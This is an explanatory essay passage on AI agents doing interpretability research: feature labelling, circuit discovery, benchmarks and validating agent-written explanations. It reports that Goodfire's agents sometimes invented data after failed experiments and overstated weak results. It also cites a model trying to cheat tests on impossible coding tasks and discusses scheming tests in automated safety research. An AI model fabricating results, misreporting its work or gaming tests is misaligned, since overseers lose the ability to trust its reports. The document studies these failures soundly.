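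A score of 87 per cent overstates how well a label would identify a rare feature in ordinary text. Half of the test passages activate the feature, but in ordinary text perhaps one passage in 10,000 does. There, a judge that wrongly accepts 10 per cent of non-activating passages would pick more than 1,000 wrong passages for each right one. The score also depends on which non-activating passages are used in the test. If they are all recipes, the broader label "transport" will score as well as "sailing boats".

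Cost is not much of an obstacle, though it depends heavily on the model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that its open-source pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 using Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which introduces a structured language for labels, puts the cost of describing all the features in one GPT-2 collection at about $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), GPT-5.2 writes the labels and GPT-5 mini tests them. Each feature costs about 2.35 cents, so 1.5 million would cost about $35,000. Testing a label takes about six times as many tokens as writing it.

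### From a pipeline to an agent

An interpretability agent can use the result of one experiment to choose the next, whereas a pipeline runs its steps in a fixed order and stops, even if the label turns out to be bad. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that does this in two loops. One loop refines the explanation of a given feature, and the other searches for features worth explaining. They tested the system mainly on SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 models.

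The refinement loop starts with an ordinary label. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them all through the model and records the activations. It then rates the label on seven measures. Some are judgements by a language model, such as the sorting test above, and others are statistics on how far apart the two sets of activations are. The agent revises the label in light of the measures on which it did worst, then tries again. If two labels with quite different meanings do about equally well, it reports the feature as polysemantic.

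Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used each language model's first label for a feature as the baseline and compared it with the model's revisions over up to four rounds of refinement. A revision ranked highest for 64 per cent of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83 per cent of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers interpret this as consistent improvement.

These percentages are much weaker evidence for revision than they look, because each original label was compared with four revised ones. If all five had been equally good, a revision would have come first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The percentages for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it. GPT-4o mini's original label came first more often than the label from any single round of revision. A fairer comparison would test the winning revision against the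 original on fresh texts.

Individual cases are more persuasive. The original label for one feature described knowledge and understanding of technology, but the agent noticed that the feature responded to informal French. Test texts that the agent wrote from its best revised label activated the feature, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations more than the controls did, while texts written from the original label showed no difference from the controls. But texts from another revision, which also described informal French in discussions of technology, activated it slightly less than the controls did. Labels with nearly the same meaning should get similar scores, so the score must depend heavily on which test texts the agent happens to write.

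Refinement took 13 language model calls and about three minutes per feature, compared with one call and seven seconds for a single attempt. With GPT-4o mini, it cost 0.61 cents per feature instead of 0.02 cents. Even so, refining 1.5 million features would cost only about $9,000.

#### Finding features to explain

The discovery loop handles an earlier step, when a researcher interested in, say, Spanish doesn't know which of many thousands of features to look at. The researcher supplies groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages. The system records every feature's activation on every prompt, groups prompts with similar activations, and looks for features more active in one group than elsewhere. With so many features, some will differ by chance, so the system corrects for the number of comparisons and drops small differences. A language model then screens the remaining candidates.

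This last filter removes most of the candidates. For five language families, the statistics produced 8,353 candidates and the screening kept 69. The step that groups the prompts seems fragile. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the true languages, it scored 0.315, well above the 0.130 and 0.118 of two standard clustering methods. With 200 prompts per language instead of 500, and 17 languages instead of 20, it scored 0.024 with the same settings. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data.

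Their best evidence comes from a network that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained to write Python code with most of its connections set to zero, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. Gao's team had spent about a day analysing by hand how the network closes quotation marks, and had identified four important neurons. The discovery loop found two of them in under two minutes. One of the neurons it missed is active for both single and double quotes. The researchers had put the two kinds of quotes in separate categories, and the loop looked for neurons whose activity differed between categories, so it could not pick out this one. The loop needed no neuron labels, but it could find only distinctions that somebody had already built into the prompts.

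### Searching a dictionary for a given concept

Tan, He and colleagues (2026) published a larger test of feature discovery, *SAEScientist-Bench*, in September 2026. They gave ten AI agents the name and description of a concept and asked each to find the one feature that best represents it. The agents searched SAE dictionaries of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. The 20 tasks covered concepts such as cats, Portuguese, tax filing and weather forecasts.

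The agents' only tool let them submit up to 64 texts of their own at a time and get back either the most active features or the activations of features they named. They didn't see the texts that Tan and colleagues would use to test their choice. People had chosen the units, the concept and the form of the answer, but each agent had to design its own experiments.

Tan and colleagues scored each choice in three ways, partly by comparison with a reference feature that human experts had selected.

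- **Rank** measures how prominent the feature is among all 131,072 when the model reads about the concept. If r is the average position of the agent's feature and r₀ that of the reference feature, the score is 100 × 2r₀ / (r + r₀), so 100 means equal prominence.
- **Activation** measures whether the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones. Perfect separation scores 100 and chance scores 0.
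- **Steering** measures whether adding the feature's direction to the model's activations makes the model write about the concept, or in the right language. A judge model rates the output from 0 to 4, and the score is the gain over the better of two controls, as a percentage of 4. One control is the unmodified model and the other uses a random direction of the same length.

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
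|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

The order of the top three means little, since they are less than a point apart and Kimi K3's score varied by almost two points between runs. All the agents came much closer to the reference on activation than on steering. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in causal validation, but the agents could not try steering while they searched, because their instrument measured only activations. The low steering scores show that a feature which detects a concept well often does little to produce it. They are weaker evidence of how good the agents would be at causal experiments.

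#### Good experiments and misread results

The agents' records show some careful work. In the search for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that was strongly active on a sentence about a pet cat. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and the feature was active on both. Opus 5 concluded that the feature was detecting the letters "cat", rejected it and chose the same feature as the human experts.

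But in one search for a Portuguese feature, the same model correctly tested its candidate on matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted it even though it was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature for patients' symptoms. Its candidate had an activation of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and GLM-5.2 called this negligible in its report. The feature was probably responding to the format of clinical documents.

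These are the errors we most want to rule out before handing over routine analysis, because a reader who saw only the list of experiments would think the work was sound. They may become less common. The agents' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model ability, so better models will probably do better at this.

#### When the agent's choice may be better

Some of the gap between agents and experts comes from the benchmark's design. Most of the reference features had to pass a check on the same texts that Tan and colleagues later used for scoring, so their high activation scores are partly a result of that selection.

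The Portuguese task shows what this can do to a score. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the reference feature with several others on texts it had written. The reference was more active on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language (33.7) than on a passage in Portuguese (21.0). Sol chose a different feature, which was inactive on the English paragraph and moderately active on the Portuguese. That feature separated the hidden test texts perfectly and scored slightly higher than the reference on steering, 88.8 against 85.0. But its average position in the dictionary was about 643, against 13 for the reference, so its rank score was

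100 × 2 × 13 / (643 + 13) ≈ 4

and its overall score was 64, against 95 for the reference. If "the Portuguese feature" means one that is active on text in Portuguese and inactive on English text about it, Sol probably made the better choice.

For property listings, the reference feature scored only 39 on steering, while two features that agents preferred scored 90 and 94 but broke the model's output in 33 and 53 per cent of cases. Which of the three best represents property listings depends on whether we want a feature for detecting the concept, producing it, or producing it without side effects. Calculation can't settle this, so the benchmark's equal weighting of its three scores is itself a choice.

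### How circuit tracing works

Labels describe what individual units respond to. To explain a behaviour, researchers also have to find out which units take part in it and how they affect each other. Patching is the most direct way to do this, but it needs a separate run of the model for each component or connection. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Arthur Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and larger models have far more.

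**Attribution.** A cheaper method estimates the effect of every patch at once. Let m be the behaviour's metric, such as the model's preference for the right name, and let a and a′ be a component's activation on the original and the altered input. Patching a′ into the original run changes m by roughly

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The derivative ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with a, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for all components. If a is 2, a′ is 5 and the derivative is −0.4, the estimated effect is −1.2. This assumes that the rate stays the same as a goes from 2 to 5. The rate often varies, for example when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, so that small changes have no effect but a large one would. A common improvement is to average the derivative over several points between the two inputs.

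Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits by pruning. Their program starts with every connection in the network and works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the model's output changes by less than a threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, the program kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. A threshold that is too low leaves a circuit too large to read, and one that is too high deletes connections that matter.

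**Attribution graphs.** When the components are polysemantic, even a correct circuit can be hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this by tracing circuits in a more readable copy of the model, called a replacement model. To build it, they trained a relative of the SAE, the cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers of neurons. Each of its features reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones, and only a few features are active at a time.

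For a given prompt, researchers keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add the transcoder's errors back as separate terms. With these held constant, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed connection strength, and a program can draw the contributions as a graph and remove the small ones. On a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, then to features that favour "Austin".

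The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers still have to check it by intervening on the original model. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In all of these methods, people choose the behaviour, the altered inputs and the metric, and a program does the rest without needing a language model. An AI agent could run them, but it is more useful for explaining the results, because the program returns only a list of components or a graph of features, and somebody has to work out what each one does. For attribution graphs, part of this work is labelling features. The pipeline in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* labels at most 100 features for each prompt, which costs no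 more than $2.35.

### Explaining what the components do

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this explanatory step separately. They needed circuits whose components had known roles, so they used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs. A compiler turned each program into a network, and further training made its parameters look more like those of an ordinary network. Because every component corresponds to a variable in the program, they could write down the correct role of all 163 components.

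The agent receives the list of components in the circuit, five examples of inputs and outputs, and a library of functions for tasks such as ablation and patching. It examines one component at a time, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test the proposal and writes the code for it. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent makes another, up to three per component. At the end it describes each component's role, gives each component one of five tags, such as "aggregator", and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

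| Language model | Correct tags | Role descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two judge models rated each description, and Khan and colleagues used the lower rating. Accuracy on the tags overstates the agents' ability. An agent that always answered "mapper", the most common tag, would be right 44 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-Coder got two thirds of the tags right even though most of its descriptions were poor. The circuits also averaged only two components, compared with 26 in the indirect object identification circuit.

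#### Where the agents fail

The agents had more trouble testing a component's role than proposing a plausible one. On a sample of 17 components that people checked by hand, the three strongest models' proposals almost always followed from what they had observed. But in one network that flags spam words, an agent proposed that a component combined evidence from earlier words, when it actually detects keywords one at a time. The agent then designed a test that left out the part about earlier words, so the test could not have exposed the mistake.

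GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, which human raters scored an average of 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code, but its tests were weaker, averaging 1.24. Typical coding errors were arrays of the wrong shape, misuse of the library's functions, and miscounting positions because of the marker at the start of the text. Better tools and newer models will probably reduce these errors. A test that doesn't measure what it should is a more serious problem because it produces no error message.

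Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without the prescribed procedure. It described the task correctly as often as the structured agent did. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from the input-output examples without loading the model. An agent can therefore do well on the task descriptions without doing any interpretability, so the task-description column of the table is the weakest evidence for premise 3.

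The models ranked differently when Khan and colleagues had them describe ten components of a circuit that Llama 3 8B, a real language model, uses to add three numbers. People rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions as correct and two as partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. When a component's activation contained information about the answer, Gemini often assumed that the component caused the answer. One circuit is too few to rank the models by, but the result suggests that success on small artificial networks may not carry over to ordinary ones.

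Even the good results cover only part of circuit analysis, because people had already chosen attention heads and layers of neurons as the units, picked the behaviour and given the agents a finished list of components. Khan and colleagues see the agents' immediate value in assisting human researchers, and want failed or incomplete experiments to stay visible so that people can review them.

### An agent with an open question

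Goodfire has given an agent more freedom. Its 2025 post *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of work with Scribe, an agent that runs experiments in the same kind of interactive notebook that researchers use. In an early trial, the company gave Scribe the *E. coli* genome, an SAE, and example code for loading both the SAE and Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It then asked Scribe to find interesting SAE features related to known biological concepts.

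Scribe chose its own experiments and reported several features. One of them, number 2812, is active on DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in their paper on Evo 2. Scribe had no target concept or metric, so in this respect its task was harder than those in SAEScientist-Bench. But it only had to match features the SAE had already extracted to concepts already known in biology. The post presents this as a surprising success from one trial, so we can't tell how often Scribe finds something worthwhile.

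A language model's broad knowledge helps with this kind of matching. If a DNA model behaves differently at TAA, TAG and TGA, an agent recognises them as the three sequences that end a gene's protein-coding region, while a machine-learning specialist might see nothing special in them. Goodfire also found that agents were surprisingly good at proposing follow-up experiments after an initial success, and that it was useful to assign several agents to the same open question because they tend to try different approaches.

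Nearly all the failures Goodfire describes make results look better than they are. When a bug or a blocked download stopped an experiment, the agent sometimes invented data and plotted the trend it expected. It described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or built its report around the one input in a hundred that worked. It also accepted obvious errors as breakthroughs, such as 100 per cent accuracy caused by a mistake in its own code. Software developers can catch many errors by running tests, but experiments have no such check, so researchers rely on experience to recognise when a result is too good to be true.

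Goodfire's main remedy was to have another AI system criticise the work. In one case, GPT-5 read the record of a session and found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Both models are now more than a year old, and the company expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved. The misread measurements in SAEScientist-Bench suggest that at least some of the habits remained in September 2026.

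Goodfire's researchers found that agents produced experiments faster than people could review them, so review became the main limit on how much agent research the team could use. The researchers also spent more of their time planning, writing down their reasoning and supervising. If other teams have the same experience, people will first use the time they save on routine analysis to check the agents' results, which will leave less time for new concepts than the strategy assumes.

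## Checking explanations that AI agents produce

Goodfire's researchers could use only as much agent research as people had time to review. Agents could remove that limit if they also did the checking. Under premise 3 they can, because standard validation counts as routine analysis. Validation is routine under the earlier test for conceptual work if the method fixes the possible answers in advance. Computing a score is routine in this sense, but deciding what the score is evidence for often isn't.

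### What a faithfulness score leaves out

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of a behaviour that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (C − A) / (M − A)

M is the full model's score on the behaviour, C is the score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and A is the score when they ablate the circuit as well. Suppose that the score is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and that M is 4.0, A is 0.5 and C is 3.3. Then the circuit's faithfulness is

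(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 80 per cent

An agent can quickly compute a circuit's faithfulness score, but somebody first has to choose the inputs and decide whether ablation means inserting zeros, averages or activations from another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tests small, reasonable changes to such choices on several published circuits, including the one for indirect objects, and reports that the scores often change significantly. A score of 80 per cent therefore depends on the method as well as the circuit. If an agent tried five versions of the method and reported only the best score, the result could be misleading even though every calculation was correct.

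A higher score isn't always better, either. The indirect object circuit includes "negative name movers", heads that lower the model's preference for the right name. Without them, the circuit might score 5.4 in the example above, a faithfulness of 140 per cent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a real case of 348 per cent, for a type of sentence whose opening words mislead the reader about its grammar. The circuit for another such type recovered only 20 per cent. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) addresses this with two measures of faithfulness, both taken over many circuit sizes. One rises with the strength of the behaviour, and the other measures the distance from 100 per cent in either direction. A circuit at 140 per cent does well on the first and badly on the second, so a researcher has to decide whether to look for a circuit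 that performs the task or one that behaves as the whole model does.

The score is also an average, so it can hide a rare mechanism, just as an average loss can hide a rare feature. Checking single sentences doesn't solve this, because a circuit and the full model can give the same output on one input while running different algorithms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that as researchers add connections to a circuit, it may come closer to the model's algorithm but match the model less well on a particular input.

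The most serious omission is that faithfulness does not measure whether the explanation is correct. It depends only on which components are listed, so if an agent swapped the descriptions of the heads that copy names and the heads that detect repeated names, the circuit would still score 80 per cent.

### Rival circuits

Even the list of components may be one of several good ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again, penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. With every connection outside the circuit set to zero, both circuits ranked the right name higher in every test sentence. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either. Two circuits drawn at random would overlap about as much. As the researchers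 collected up to 20 circuits this way, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit of this kind is one of many valid ways to produce the behaviour, and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism. However, when they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model got only 46 per cent of sentences right, which is roughly chance, even though it contains nearly all of the second circuit, which gets every sentence right when it runs alone. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the search has switched off the connections around it. In the second case, the search may have assembled parts of the model into a circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

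*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) suggests that a circuit that is complete as well as faithful should be relatively unique, but acknowledges that completeness is hard to test and that circuits people found by hand may be an unreliable standard. The choice between competing circuits can matter in practice, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An agent could easily run 20 searches instead of one, but more computing won't settle whether the results are 20 explanations, one explanation with 20 versions, or no explanation at all, because that depends on what a circuit is.

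### An agent that seemed to match the experts

Researchers need something to judge the descriptions against, and the obvious choice is published work by people. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and then investigated why the results were so good.

Their agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 prompts for a task and the finished list of components in a circuit, and studies one component at a time. Its tools show which tokens a head attends to, which next tokens a component's output favours, and what changes when the agent patches in an activation from another prompt. In each round the agent reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses and chooses experiments to decide between them, often using prompts it writes itself. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components by function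 and describes each group.

The circuits came from six published analyses. Two cover identifying indirect objects, one in GPT-2 small and one in the small open model Pythia-160M. The others cover completing a range of years, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and tracking which box contains which object. The smallest circuit has 8 heads and the largest has 64. The list for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 18 heads and leaves out the backup name movers.

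GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published group descriptions. Haklay and colleagues counted how often it chose the group in which the human researchers had put the component, and they also compared the agent's grouping directly with the researchers'. On these measures the agent looked competitive with the experts, although it usually fell short of a perfect match. A much simpler system, in which Claude wrote its descriptions in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results, also looked competitive.

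Matching is an easy test to pass when there are few groups to choose from. The circuit for years has only two groups. Eight attention heads find the starting year, and four layers of neurons do the comparing. Anyone could reproduce this grouping by separating the heads from the neuron layers.

#### What the agreement concealed

Some of the published answers were doubtful, so an agent can lose marks for a correct description. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of general text. It attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The earlier researchers had described the head's role in one task, however, and it may behave more regularly there. In the box-tracking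 circuit, a group of 40 heads is supposed to fetch the right object, but on 500 examples some of them did not behave as such heads should.

The comparison also didn't measure how each system reached its answer. While studying a head that copies names, the agent wrote a prompt in which a company sends a proposal to a client, to test whether the head works for organisations as well as people. The one-pass system couldn't run such tests, but it scored about the same. Matching also wouldn't penalise a bad argument attached to a good label. For example, the agent's final report claimed that the head's specialisation in human names "makes evolutionary sense", but it would still match well because it described the head's job well enough.

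The third problem was memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. This had not been obvious from the agent's behaviour, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and made mistakes even though it knew the findings. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said that it didn't know the study, but it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Because so few circuits have been studied well, a good guess can be mistaken for a discovery.

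To find out how far the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results. They replaced each result with

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

where α = 0 leaves the result intact and α = 1 leaves only noise. Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the systems were using the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Memory could explain this, but so could the repetition in the data, since a pattern that recurs across ten prompts can survive a good deal of shuffling. Memory is therefore not the whole explanation of the agent's success, but the test can't show how large a part it played.

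#### Scoring the groups without a human answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their parameters should make little difference to the model. The researchers exchange the parameters that determine where two heads attend and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. They do the same for the parameters that determine what the heads write. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes.

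Good groups should contain heads that are close to each other and far from the rest. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads in each circuit.

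| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groupings scored better than random ones on all five circuits, so the measure carries some information. On four of the circuits, the agent's better-scoring groupings also tended to be closer to the published ones. The exception was Pythia-160M, where the correlation was 0.03.

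Still, the published groups score far below 1. They score 0.02 for the colour circuit, and either the groups or the measure could be at fault. Two heads in different layers might do the same job on differently encoded inputs, in which case exchanging their parameters would break both. The measure covers only attention heads, which is why the circuit for years is missing from the table. Most importantly, it scores how an agent groups the heads, not how it describes them, so an agent could group the heads correctly and describe all of them wrongly without lowering its score. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and say that it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

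### Convincing errors without sabotage

People had already studied these circuits, so the researchers could go back and find out what was wrong with the comparison. For a new model, nobody has earlier findings to check against. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume that the research agents aren't covertly pursuing their own goals either, and argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong.

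Bowkis and colleagues first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent people may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, but people reliably recognise one in a photograph. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one.

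#### Why errors gather where reviewers are weakest

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 circuit explanations and 100 are wrong. Reviewers can spot the fault in 80 of these, such as a broken control or a label that contradicts its examples. In the other 20, the agent has mistaken a correlation for a cause, and the reviewers make the same mistake. After the developers train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, its next 1,000 explanations include 8 obvious errors and another 20 subtle ones. The reviewers now reject 8 explanations instead of 80, and may reasonably feel they can check less. But 20 wrong explanations still get past them, and that number could rise if training favours whatever looks convincing.

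AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", from which the model may infer that it is being tested. And because agents work fast, reviewers face pressure to approve work faster.

#### Ten reports that share a fault

The other half of the argument applies even if every result is sound, up to its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is safe. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may provide little more evidence than one paper if all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave.

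The same applies to a batch of circuit explanations. Suppose ten AI-written reports each examine part of a model and find no mechanism for deception, and each report has a 20 per cent chance of missing one that is there. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten reports miss it is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. Now suppose all the reports used the same SAE, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its dictionary has no entry that is active on this kind of deception. Then all ten reports miss the mechanism at least one time in 20. A reviewer could not discover this by checking the reports one by one, because each correctly describes what the dictionary contains.

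The labels in a real batch would share more than a dictionary. The same language model may have written them all, and the same judge may have scored them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers also share biases. One could base the assessment on a few key reports, but then someone has to trust the agent that selected them.

#### How strong the argument is

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has undetected errors too, but argue that those of AI agents will be harder to find. This claim has not been tested directly, and their evidence from current models concerns errors that people did catch. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Their argument about the consequences of a mistake is stronger. Most sciences correct their errors by trying again, as physics eventually did with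 the ether, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may not get another chance.

Interpretability may have had a mild form of this problem before agents arrived. One criticism of its work from a few years ago is that researchers could publish an interesting result after explaining perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of a behaviour, as measured by how well a method reconstructed the activations, while the things that matter for safety might appear only at 99 per cent or beyond. The 40 to 60 per cent range is a rough illustration. Even if all the results were correct, researchers could easily mistake a rising score for progress towards understanding. The field changed course partly because outsiders objected. If agents multiply the output a hundredfold and the number of sceptical readers stays the same, such a correction will probably take longer.

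### The reply that much of validation is crisp

Interpretability has an advantage over most of the research that Bowkis and colleagues discuss. Researchers can copy, alter and rerun the program they are studying as often as they like, so a claim about a mechanism usually has implications they can test.

Researchers can build networks whose mechanisms they know and ask agents to explain them, as Khan and colleagues did with small transformers. An agent can't rely on memory to explain these networks, and Khan and colleagues left out two indirect object tasks to make sure. Removing the agent's validation stage reduced how often it correctly described the circuit's task by 1 to 14 percentage points, with a drop for every language model. Gemini's poor results on Llama 3 8B are one reason for caution. Chen and colleagues give another, which is that such benchmarks assume a single correct circuit,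 so a valid alternative would count as an error.

Barez and colleagues define three causal measures that an agent could compute for any circuit. Necessity is the share of the model's performance that disappears when researchers ablate the circuit. If the score falls from 4.0 to 1.0, necessity is 75 per cent. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when only the circuit is active. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on other behaviours. They recommend also measuring necessity and sufficiency for random sets of components of the same size, to account for damage that any ablation would cause.

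**Held-out predictions.** A good explanation should help people predict what the model will do on inputs that were not used to write it. Barez and colleagues measure this as the gain in people's accuracy. If people predict 80 per cent of outputs correctly with the explanation and 65 per cent without it, its value is 15 points. This check comes closest to testing the wording of an explanation, because people would make wrong predictions if two descriptions were swapped. Studies with people are slow and expensive, but a language model could replace the people, and developers could use its accuracy as a reward in training.

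AI systems can also check whether a study did what its report claims. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a checker that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings hold on new data or models. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. The checker agreed with human experts on more than 80 per cent of checklist items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found, and reported 51 that they had missed. In one project, an agent had computed a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the model using only a subset of the examples. The checker got 0.72 each time. The second figure is better, but the difference showed that the original evaluation was unsound.

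The checker needed to run the code. When Bai and colleagues let it read only the report, or read the code without running it, its agreement with the human experts fell to about 45 per cent, and it marked too many projects as failures. An AI reviewer that judges an explanation only by reading it is therefore a poor safeguard. The 51 extra failures call for some caution because the checker ran three times and a single adverse verdict counted as a failure. The human experts were three of the authors, and only one of them examined each project.

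These results partly address the worry about volume, since agents can check each other's work wherever a program can confirm the answer, but the worry about shared blind spots remains. The checklist came from people and includes whether an effect is large enough and whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, yet a project can pass every item and still use a dictionary that lacks the feature everyone is looking for.

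### Dividing the checks between agents and people

Agents can take over checks that produce a number or a reproducible failure: rerunning the code, recomputing faithfulness with several kinds of ablation, comparing a circuit with random ones, searching for rival explanations, and writing new inputs to find where a description fails. A different model from the one that wrote the explanation should run these checks, although models trained on similar text will still make some of the same mistakes. Agents should also report the tests that failed. In the study by Khan and colleagues, if all three of the agent's hypotheses failed, it kept the last one as a tentative explanation. This misleads readers only if they can't tell which explanations are tentative, as in a batch of a thousand labels that all look alike.

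People still have to set the standards for explanations. An agent can establish that a head attends to the previous token 42 per cent of the time, but a person has to decide whether that makes it a previous-token head. Barez and colleagues admit that the thresholds in their own framework may be arbitrary and that other measures might be equally good. People also have to choose which inputs matter, decide whether two rival circuits amount to the same explanation, and notice when ten reports rest on the same assumption. Each of these decisions changes what counts as evidence, so each meets the test for conceptual work. Premise 3 therefore holds for the calculations in validation but not for the standards behind them. People can still move to conceptual work, provided that some of them work on standards of evidence and keep reading individual explanations.

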